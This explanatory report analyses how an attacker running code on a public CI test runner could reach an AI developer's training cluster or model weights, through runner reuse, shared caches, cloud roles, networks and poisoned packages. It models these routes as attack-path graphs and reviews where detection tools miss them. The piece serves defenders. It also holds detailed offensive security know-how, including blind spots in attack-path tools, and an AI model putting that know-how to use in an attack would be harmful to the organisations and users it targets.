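To keep an attacker on a test runner from reaching the training cluster, the company has to put its runners on a network with no route to the cluster. A separate cloud account doesn't guarantee this, because companies often connect the private networks of several accounts. An allow-list of machines the runners can reach is safer than a block-list, which someone would have to update whenever the company built a new cluster.

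*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants in an industry meeting suggested cutting off a build job's outbound network access once it has downloaded its dependencies. They considered this more reliable than using only reputation scores for packages. This is harder for tests that download models partway through. The runner agent also has to stay connected to GitHub, so the owner would need to run the job in a separate container or virtual machine and disconnect only that.

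### Software: an altered package that training machines install

An intruder who alters PyTorch itself doesn't need a connection between the test machine and a training cluster, because the cluster's owner installs the altered code. This could happen even on a cluster with no internet connection, since its software still has to be brought in from outside. This route could reach many organizations at once, including companies that have never lent a machine to a public project.

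Container images and model files can carry altered code in the same way. Loading a model in some formats can run code hidden in the file, which is why PyTorch's policy states that "Pytorch models are programs". If a test runner can write to a model store that training machines also use, an intruder there could plant a harmful file in the store. PyTorch recommends the safetensors format, which is safest, or a loading mode that accepts only weights.

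An altered component can reach PyTorch's users, as happened in December 2022. Attackers published a malicious package on PyPI under the name torchtriton, which was also the name of a component of PyTorch's nightly builds (test versions released every day). Python's standard installer chose the package on PyPI over the genuine one on PyTorch's own site. For about five days, people who installed a nightly build could get a program that took sensitive data from their machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, cites the case as an example of an attack through a dependency.

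The attackers did this without a runner. But someone who used a runner to get PyTorch's publishing credentials could cause similar harm, and could alter the main package instead of one component of the test versions.

Stolen credentials have led to harmful releases elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes attackers who found a leaked but unrevoked master key for LiteLLM, software that connects programs to many language models. They used the key to steal GitHub tokens, took over a release pipeline and published a PyPI package that stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

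There is less evidence for the final step, from an altered package into a training cluster. When Vanderlee and Carrera describe TeamPCP's attempts to move from compromised AI software into wider networks, they don't mention training clusters or weights.

### Delay and uncertainty

An intruder who alters a package can't control who installs it or when. A team may keep the same version of PyTorch throughout a long training run, and registries often remove malicious packages quickly. In March 2026, North Korean attackers added a malicious dependency to axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads. According to Vanderlee and Carrera, npm removed the altered versions within three hours, but Google still had to help affected customers in 13 countries.

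Suppose an organization builds a new software image every D days, always with the newest version of a package, and a malicious version is available for T days. If the attack starts at a random time, the chance that a build picks up the malicious version is roughly T/D, or 100% if T is longer than D. If the organization also refuses any version less than c days old, the chance falls to (T − c)/D, or zero if c is longer than T.

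| Time the malicious version is available | Daily builds | Weekly builds | Weekly builds with a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, as with axios | 12.5% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 5 days, as with torchtriton | 100% | 71% | 29% |

Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, has applied a three-day waiting period by default. Waiting helps only if someone else discovers the problem in the meantime. A program that steals passwords from every machine is fairly easy to notice, but one that does nothing until it detects a large training cluster might remain available for months.

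### Pinning, verifying and rebuilding packages

Pinning a package to an exact version stops the installer from choosing a newer one, but it doesn't guarantee that the files in that release stay the same. According to Vanderlee and Carrera, attackers who compromised the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages used stolen tokens to poison old releases that users had pinned. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old. An organization can protect itself against changes to releases of any age by checking each file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does.

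A hash check proves that a file is the one the organization chose, but that file may already have been harmful, so someone still has to examine each new version before approving it. Vanderlee and Carrera also recommend installing Python packages only from a private, vetted index. Such an index would have prevented the torchtriton mix-up if it had contained only the genuine package.

Building a package from source gives stronger protection against tampering that happens after the code leaves the repository. If an intruder replaced a PyTorch package in the release bucket, an organization that built its own copy would not receive the replacement. But if the intruder had changed the source code, the organization's build would include the harmful code.

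Some projects have reproducible builds, meaning that building the same source in the same way always produces identical files. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), an account of a similar meeting with government participants, explains that this makes the output verifiable. An organization can compare its own build with the published package, and a difference is a reason to investigate.

Rebuilding can be a lot of work. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (2025), a study of Java packages, found that it is often hard to identify the right source code, and that builds can fail if the tools or commands differ from the originals. For full protection, the organization also has to rebuild every dependency. PyTorch is probably even harder to rebuild, because its GPU versions rely on NVIDIA libraries whose source code isn't public.

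### What RAND and AI developers advise

RAND's guidance on securing model weights has five security levels, each aimed at more capable attackers than the last. At level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, machines that store weights must not also run less secure applications, which would rule out using them for public tests. Any code that accesses the weights should use as little outside code as possible.

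The same level requires suppliers whose code could access sensitive material to be as secure as the AI company itself. Applied literally, this would require PyTorch to match the security of every company that trains models with it, which seems unrealistic for a project that runs strangers' code. At level 4, which is meant to stop most state-sponsored attacks, RAND says that popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass a strict review because they have so many dependencies. A company would have to put great effort into securing one of these platforms or build its own.

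RAND also recommends limiting how much data can leave the machines that store the weights. This could prevent a theft even after an altered package has reached those machines. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the whole. Copying a tenth would still take about 28 years.

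Some of the experts RAND consulted thought these limits would be very useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits do little to protect training methods, which can fit in a small file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that CI systems and package stores are especially sensitive because they contain research code and may have broad access to the rest of the company.

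The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter separation for companies that want to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Weights would stay in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections, and only tested and signed code could run there. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and they would run experiments with less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere.

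The draft also requires companies to hold everything from outside, including code, in a physically separate area until it has been screened. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content from a sophisticated attacker, so an enclave could still receive an altered package. The limits on outgoing data would make it hard for the package to send out the weights, but it could still sabotage the training.

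AI companies have adopted some of these measures. Anthropic limits the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, requires two people to authorize access to the weights, and allows only approved programs to run on employees' devices. It designed these controls mainly to stop non-state attackers and expected the first version to be imperfect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also recommends allowing only approved software and closely supervising who can access the weights.

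These controls should help against an intruder who arrives from a public test machine, since they don't depend on where an attack began. They are weaker against altered software. A list of approved programs would block an unknown tool, but it would allow a harmful version of PyTorch that the company had already approved.

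## How isolation changes the attack-path graph

The nodes of an attack-path graph are the people, machines, credentials and stores that an attacker might control, and the edges show how control of one can lead to control of the next. In a graph that runs from an outside contributor to a company's model weights, using a fresh machine for every job removes only one of the four main routes. Separating privileged jobs, cloud roles, networks and caches removes all four, even if the owner never rebuilds the test machine.

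### Attack graphs and their assumptions

*A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis* (Ammann, Pamula et al., 2005) describes an attack path as a chain of exploits in which each one sets up the next. All the possible paths together form the attack graph.

In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler proposed software that would build an attack-path graph from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and tools. Edges can stand for actions by the attacker or by an "unwitting assistant", such as a user who runs an infected program. In an attack through a test runner, the project's release job may be the unwitting assistant.

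An attack-path graph can become very large if each node describes the state of a whole fleet. Fifty runners, each either captured or not, give 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports that an early tool had this kind of problem even on moderate-sized networks. The paper's "logical attack graph" instead links each thing an attacker could gain to the facts that make it possible, such as a setting on one machine. Doubling the network might then make the graph four or eight times larger, rather than square the number of nodes.

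Many methods also keep the graph small by assuming that attackers never lose access they have gained. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that such methods can't represent real-world situations. The assumption is reasonable for a password whose theft nobody has noticed, but wrong for an ephemeral runner, which the owner destroys along with whatever the intruder left there. A tool that still counted the runner as compromised would show no benefit from rebuilding it.

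### From contributor to weights

The graph for a public test runner has twelve nodes. The table gives the condition for each edge and marks the edges that need two conditions at once.

| From | To | Condition | Two at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Untrusted job | A maintainer approves the run, or the approval setting exempts the contributor | No |
| Untrusted job | Machine | The job can leave a program or altered file behind | No |
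| Machine | Later job | The machine survives until the job arrives, and GitHub assigns the job to that machine | Yes |
| Later job | Write token | The job's token has write permission | No |
| Later job | Publishing secret | The job receives the secret | No |
| Write token | Publishing secret | The token can change a script that a privileged workflow runs, and can start that workflow | Yes |
| Publishing secret | Package | The secret is enough to publish without a manual step | No |
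| Untrusted job | Shared cache | The job can write to the cache | No |
| Shared cache | Package | A release build uses the altered entry | No |
| Untrusted job | Instance role | The machine has a role, and the job can reach the metadata service | Yes |
| Instance role | Weight store | The role can read the store | No |
| Untrusted job | Internal network | The machine is on that network | No |
| Internal network | Training cluster | The network has a route to the cluster, and a training job there accepts the connection | Yes |
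| Package | Training cluster | The cluster's owner installs the altered version | No |
| Training cluster | Weight store | The process under the attacker's control can read the weights | No |

If several edges lead to the same node, the attacker needs only one of them. The owner can remove an edge that requires two conditions by eliminating either one. For example, a powerful role doesn't help the attacker if test jobs can't reach the metadata service.

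Maintainers can easily expose a write token by accident. *Granite* (2025) explains that GitHub grants token permissions to a whole job, so any action in the job can use them. If one step of a long test job needs to post a comment or update a file, an intruder on the machine can use the same permission throughout the job.

Once the contributor's code is running, an intruder has four possible routes. If the machine is reused, the intruder can wait for a later job, take its credentials and alter a package that the training cluster installs. The intruder can also alter a package through the shared cache, without needing any of the project's credentials. An instance role may give direct access to the weight store, and the network may give direct access to the cluster. In 2023, Khan and Stawinski used machine reuse at PyTorch to obtain keys for the release storage, but stopped before altering a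 package.

### When each edge exists

Most edges in the table exist only some of the time. Suppose the intruder's job starts at time c, on a machine that the owner will destroy or rebuild at time e. Each route then has its own timing condition:

| Route | What has to happen, and when |
|---|---|
| Machine reuse | A privileged job runs on the machine after c and before e |
| Shared cache | A release build reads the altered entry after the intruder writes it and before it expires |
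| Instance role | Nothing further; the intruder's own job can use the role |
| Network | A training job that the machine can reach is running at some moment between c and e |

If every job gets a fresh machine, e is when the intruder's job ends. No other job can run on that machine before then, so the machine-reuse route disappears. This assumes that each job has the machine to itself, unlike jobs in containers that share a host.

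A fresh machine has no effect on the conditions for the cache or the role, because they don't depend on the time e. The network condition does, so the intruder now has perhaps an hour instead of months. But a long training run could easily be under way when the test starts, and the intruder can try again with another pull request.

Timing also affects how much an alarm helps. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), a study of attack paths in corporate networks, measures the "response time" administrators have between an attacker meeting a defence and reaching the end of the path. This could be days on the machine-reuse route but minutes with an instance role. Phillips and Swiler suggested checking for an attack step at intervals shorter than the average time the step takes. A daily inspection of the machine could meet that standard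 for machine reuse but not for an instance role.

### Four configurations

Consider one project with four possible set-ups.

In configuration A, one persistent machine runs contributors' tests as well as privileged jobs. The machine is on the company's internal network, has an instance role that can read training storage, and shares a cache with release builds. The cache is in separate storage, so it outlasts any one machine.

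Configuration B uses a fresh machine for each job but changes nothing else.

In configuration C, a persistent machine runs only contributors' tests. Its jobs get read-only tokens and no secrets. The machine has no role that grants useful access, and it is on a separate network with no route to internal systems. The tests keep a cache on the machine's own disk. Release builds run elsewhere and don't use that cache.

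Configuration D is the same as C but with a fresh machine for each test.

| | Machine reuse | Shared cache | Instance role | Network | Can one test job affect another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | Open | Open | Open | Yes |
| B | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Yes, through the cache |
| C | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Yes |
| D | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | No |

B and C both close the machine-reuse route. B does so by removing the edge from the machine to a later job. C keeps that edge but removes the edges from the later job to a write token or a publishing secret, so an intruder can still watch later jobs but can't steal either credential from them.

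C may suit a project that has only one eight-GPU server and can't take it out of service after every test. C requires separate machines for releases, but release builds mostly compile code and often don't need a GPU.

The remaining weakness in C is that contributors can interfere with one another's test results. D prevents this because the intruder's program and the cache on the disk are deleted with the machine. The owner would lose this benefit by later giving the fresh machines a shared cache that contributors' jobs could write to.

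### Putting numbers on the routes

Suppose an intruder whose code is already running in a test job has a 0.3 chance of reaching training infrastructure through machine reuse, 0.1 through the shared cache, 0.2 through the instance role and 0.1 through the network. These chances are illustrative, because nobody has the data to measure them. If they are independent, the chance that at least one route works is:

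P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

| Configuration | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 55% |
| B | 1 − 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 35% |
| C and D | 1 − 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 0% |

Adding the four chances would give 70% for A, which is too high because it double-counts cases where an intruder could succeed by two routes.

With these numbers, machine reuse is the best single route to close. Removing only the role from A would leave 43%, and removing only the cache or the network would leave 50%. But closing all three while keeping the persistent machine and privileged jobs would leave 30%, slightly better than B.

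The ranking depends on the numbers. If the test machines had a very broad role, so that its chance was 0.6 instead of 0.2, A would be 77%, B would still be 68%, and a fresh machine would make little difference.

The calculation keeps B's network chance at 0.1, though the shorter time on the machine might lower it. If it fell to 0.05, the result for B would be 32%.

Each route's chance is the product of the chances of its steps. For instance, machine reuse would have a chance of 0.3 if a privileged job arrives with chance 0.8, its credentials are enough to alter a package with chance 0.75, and the cluster installs that package with chance 0.5. Phillips and Swiler used logarithms to turn such products into sums. The negative natural logarithms of these three chances are 0.22, 0.29 and 0.69, which add up to 1.20. The instance role's total is 1.61, and the cache and network each have 2.30. The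 most likely route has the smallest total, so ordinary shortest-path software can find it even in a graph with thousands of edges.

The total risk depends on every path, not only the most likely one. Going from A to B lowers the chance that the best single path works from 30% to 20%, and the chance that at least one path works from 55% to 35%. Phillips and Swiler also expected the weights to be rough estimates, so they recommended looking at all the paths close to the best one.

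### Shared causes

The four routes are probably not independent. One hurried administrator may attach a broad role to a server, connect it to the internal network and let release builds use its cache. A security team that notices an intruder may also close every route at once.

A simple example shows the effect. Suppose half of all projects are careful and have no open routes. The other half are careless, and each route has twice the chance given above. The averages are still 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, but the combined results change:

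| | Careful projects | Careless projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 85% | 42% |
| B | 0% | 62% | 31% |

The gain from fresh machines is now about 12 percentage points, down from 19. The averages also don't show that the careless projects are in much greater danger than the original calculation suggested.

If nothing is known about how the routes are related, the four probabilities only show that A is between 30% and 70% and B is between 20% and 40%. The lower figures apply if the less likely routes work only when the most likely one does, and the upper figures apply if no two routes ever work at the same time.

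Some of the dependence comes from the graph itself, since the machine-reuse and shared-cache routes both rely on the training cluster installing an altered package. If the cluster's owner checks packages carefully, both routes may fail. Phillips and Swiler noticed a similar dependence in attacks that need two user accounts, because an attacker who can get into one can often get into the other. They suggested treating the pair as a single event. An owner could likewise estimate the chance of installation once and apply it to both routes.

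### Why a zero in the model is not a zero in the world

C and D have a 0% chance because the model assumes that every control works. Real controls can fail, for example when someone attaches the wrong role, forgets to close a firewall rule opened for a weekend, or points a release build at the test cache.

Suppose each of C's four controls has a 5% chance of having failed unnoticed, which would restore the original chance of success for the route it protects. The routes then have chances of 0.015, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.005, and the total is about 3.5%, roughly a sixteenth of A's figure. One mistake could also disable several controls, for example if an administrator moved the test machine back into the group for release builds.

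Phillips and Swiler generally left edges with zero probability out of the graph. This makes the graph easier to read, but an owner who looks at it later can't see which controls keep a route closed. It is safer to keep the edge, give it a small probability and note the setting it depends on.

C and D have the same score in the model, but mistakes do less harm in D. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone accidentally sends a privileged job to the test machine. An intruder who stayed on C's machine for a year would have a 22% chance (1 − 0.98¹²) of being there when it happened. In D, the job would get its own fresh machine, so an intruder from an earlier test would already be gone.

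### What remains under D

Isolating the test machine (D) does not stop a maintainer from approving and merging malicious code. The code would then pass through the genuine release build into a package, which the training cluster might install. Isolation can't block this path because it doesn't use the test machine after the contributor's own test.

Test results offer little protection against malicious code. D keeps other people's jobs from changing a result, but a contributor's code still runs in its own test and may be able to make that test pass. Reviewers can treat a pass as evidence that a change works if it was made in good faith, but not as evidence that it is free of malicious code.

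Release jobs can also run harmful code that no contributor submitted, through compromised third-party actions. Fares and colleagues cite a March 2025 attack in which someone altered the popular action tj-actions/changed-files. In another case, an attacker redirected the "v5" version label of an action from the security company Xygeni to malicious code, which gave the attacker remote control of runners in projects that used the label. If a release job used a compromised action, the attacker would get the job's credentials directly.

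*Granite* presents a partial remedy, a system built on GitHub's self-hosted runner that works out which permissions each step of a job needs and limits the step to them while the job runs. The system could stop a compromised step from using permissions meant for another step, but it wouldn't make the compiled package safe if the compromised step had a legitimate reason to change the code.

D also leaves open attacks through stolen maintainer accounts, altered machine images and flaws in the software or firmware that separates jobs. Controls at the far end of the graph, such as limits on data leaving the weight store, help against all of these.

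### What BloodHound records about runners

An owner with hundreds of repositories can't draw this graph by hand. BloodHound, a tool from the security company SpecterOps, maps attack paths through an organisation's accounts and computers, and its OpenGraph feature lets people add other systems. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) announced a GitHub extension in March that covers paths to important repositories and secrets, as well as paths from GitHub into other platforms.

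The extension does record runner reuse, through an edge called GH_CanInterceptJob in version 1.4.0. SpecterOps defines this edge to mean that a persistent self-hosted runner can intercept a job that GitHub may schedule on it. It is the edge from machine to later job in the graph above. According to SpecterOps, ready-made searches list the runners that could intercept jobs with secrets, broad write tokens or access to cloud identities. The write-token search looks for the kind of combination that Khan and Stawinski found at PyTorch by reading logs.

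The extension covers only part of the full graph:

| Part of the graph | Does the GitHub extension record it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider's code reaches a runner | Apparently only through an unsafe privileged workflow |
| Machine reuse | Yes |
| Write tokens and secrets in later jobs | Yes, as far as the workflow files show them |
| Shared cache | No |
| Packages | No |
| Instance role | No |
| Internal network and training cluster | No, but other extensions could add them |
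| When jobs run | No, only their order within one workflow |

The extension has an edge for "pwn requests", which SpecterOps starts from anyone who can read and fork a repository with a vulnerable workflow. The edge for ordinary access to a runner starts from a repository or branch. The published list has no edge for the approval setting or for an outsider whose ordinary fork pull request runs on a GPU server. The owner of a public project could therefore see that a runner can intercept release jobs without seeing that a stranger can get onto that runner.

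SpecterOps's tool draws the interception edge unless GitHub's records explicitly mark the runner as ephemeral. It can therefore omit the edge for a runner in GitHub's ephemeral mode that restarts on the same unclean disk, even though the danger remains. It can also show a machine as persistent when the owner wipes it after every job without using that mode.

An edge can also be missing for other reasons. If a workflow chooses its runner at run time, the tool can't work out the match in advance, and SpecterOps warns that the missing edge doesn't mean the job is safe. According to SpecterOps, the edge from a repository to a runner also disappears if the runner's group accepts only named workflows. One of those workflows may still be designed to run contributors' code.

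According to SpecterOps, the mapping tool leaves self-hosted runners out of the attack-path graph when it collects data for a whole enterprise, unless the owner supplies an extra access token. The permission this token needs also lets its holder manage runners, so the owner has to protect the tool as carefully as the systems it maps.

The extension covers cloud access through identity federation, but not access through an instance role attached to the runner's machine. SpecterOps' *Repository can assume this cloud identity via OIDC federation* describes an edge from GitHub to AWS and Azure identities for jobs that use federation. If a project switched to federation but left the old instance role on its test runners, the graph would show the federated access but omit what the runners could still reach through that role.

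OpenGraph could fill some of these gaps. *GL_HostedOn* documents an edge in GitLabHound, a similar extension for GitLab, that links a runner to the computer it runs on by matching IP addresses. With an edge like this for GitHub, an owner could extend the path from the runner to the computer's other connections. runZero, which sells network inventory software, has published a tool that imports its asset inventory into BloodHound. runZero's own attack graphs also use data on network layout and routing, which an owner would need to check whether a test machine can reach a training cluster. Someone would still have to add caches and packages to the graph.

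SpecterOps is still improving the extension and describes its research on GitHub attack paths as ongoing. An older copy of *GH_RepoRunner* already listed whether a runner was ephemeral but didn't mention intercepted jobs, so the edge for them was probably added later.

### Cloud attack-path products

Cloud companies sell similar tools for their own platforms, and these tools are stronger at the training end of the graph. Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* describes simulated attacks on resources the owner has marked as valuable, which can include storage buckets, AI models and training pipelines. Microsoft's *Identify attack paths and choke points* covers AI workloads on Azure, Amazon and Google services.

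Both products focus on outside attackers. Google's simulations always start from the public internet, and its scores don't account for insiders or third-party infrastructure. GitHub is third-party infrastructure to Google, so the simulations probably don't include an attack that begins with a pull request and reaches a runner as an ordinary job. Google warns that a score of 0 does not mean there is no risk.

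Microsoft starts each attack path from a weakness that an outsider could observe, such as an exposed address or a leaked credential. This keeps the list of paths short, and Microsoft notes that some customers may see none. A CI runner that accepts no incoming connections might not qualify as a starting point, even though anyone on GitHub can send it code.

A company could combine the two kinds of tool by marking its test runners as already compromised and checking what an attacker could reach from there. This would cover the instance role and perhaps the network, but it wouldn't show whether a later job or release build would give the attacker something useful.

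### What a snapshot misses and what it invents

Attack-path tools mostly work from snapshots, so they can miss short-lived runners. Google Cloud runs its simulations about every six hours, and creating a new machine doesn't trigger one. A runner that exists for an hour has about a one in six chance of being there when a simulation starts, and one that exists for ten minutes has about a 3% chance. An owner can avoid this problem by checking the template that creates the runners, since the template is always there.

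Connections can be short-lived too. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives an example with four computers numbered 0 to 3. The defender wants to keep 0 and 1 apart from 2 and 3. At even steps, 0 connects to 1, and 2 connects to 3. At odd steps, 0 connects to 2, and 1 connects to 3. A defender who looks at an even step sees no connection between the two sides and blocks nothing, but an attacker can go from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next.

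A nightly release build could create the same blind spot. If the build uses a test machine for one hour in every 24, a defender who checks once at a random time will miss it 96% of the time. Under Takashita's formula, a defender who watches for w consecutive hours has a w/24 chance of seeing the build, so one who watches for 12 hours would see it only half the time.

Watching for a full day would be enough if the schedule never changed, but people can also start some workflows by hand. Takashita shows that watching for part of a cycle gives no protection if the attacker can choose when the connection appears. At PyTorch, the researchers used a stolen token to start a weekly workflow. Working out from the settings which jobs could run on a machine is therefore safer than relying on a record of past jobs. BloodHound's interception edge uses this approach, but it also shows some paths that nobody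 can ever use.

The opposite error comes from combining events from different times in one graph. Suppose a machine runs a release job on Monday and a stranger's test on Tuesday, and the owner then wipes it. A graph of the whole week connects the stranger to the release job through the machine, but that path was never usable because the release job had finished before the stranger arrived.

In a network that changes over time, a "time-respecting path" is a sequence of connections that occur in the right order, as *Temporal Networks* (2011) explains. *Graph Metrics for Temporal Networks* (2013) gives an example in which a graph that combines contacts from different times shows several paths from one node to another, but no time-respecting path exists because the first node contacts both possible intermediaries only after their contact with the second. According to *A map of approaches to temporal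 networks* (2021), reducing such a network to a static one always loses information or changes what the nodes mean.

BloodHound Enterprise can combine data from different times in one graph because it keeps nodes and edges that no longer appear in its scans. SpecterOps gives a default retention period of seven days for most of them, so that one incomplete scan doesn't remove a real computer from the graph. If the same rule applies to GitHub runners, the graph could show dozens of machines that the owner has already destroyed. Microsoft's list of attack paths can also show a path for up to 24 hours after the owner has fixed it.

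An attack path can be real even if its parts never exist at the same time. On Monday, a stranger's test might alter a file in the shared cache an hour before its machine is removed, and a release build might read that file on Wednesday. A snapshot of the system at any one moment would miss this connection, and deleting every path whose parts never coexisted would remove it. The graph needs a separate node for the cache to show how Monday's test affects Wednesday's release.

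To tell real attack paths from false ones, a tool needs a record of when each item in the graph existed. Cartography, an open-source inventory tool, records when it first created and last updated each repository's entry, according to its *Github Schema*. These are scan times, and the machine or repository may have existed before or after them. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) describes a more useful cloud inventory that stores both when something existed and when the system observed it.

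For runners, the owner would need to know when machines were created and destroyed, when jobs started and ended, and when jobs wrote and read cache entries. The records also have to be precise enough to order those events. *Computing Time-varying Network Reliability using Binary Decision Diagrams* (2025) distinguishes paths whose times must strictly increase from paths that can include several steps at the same time. If an inventory records only the date, a tool that requires increasing times would miss an intruder who steals a token and uses it on the same day.
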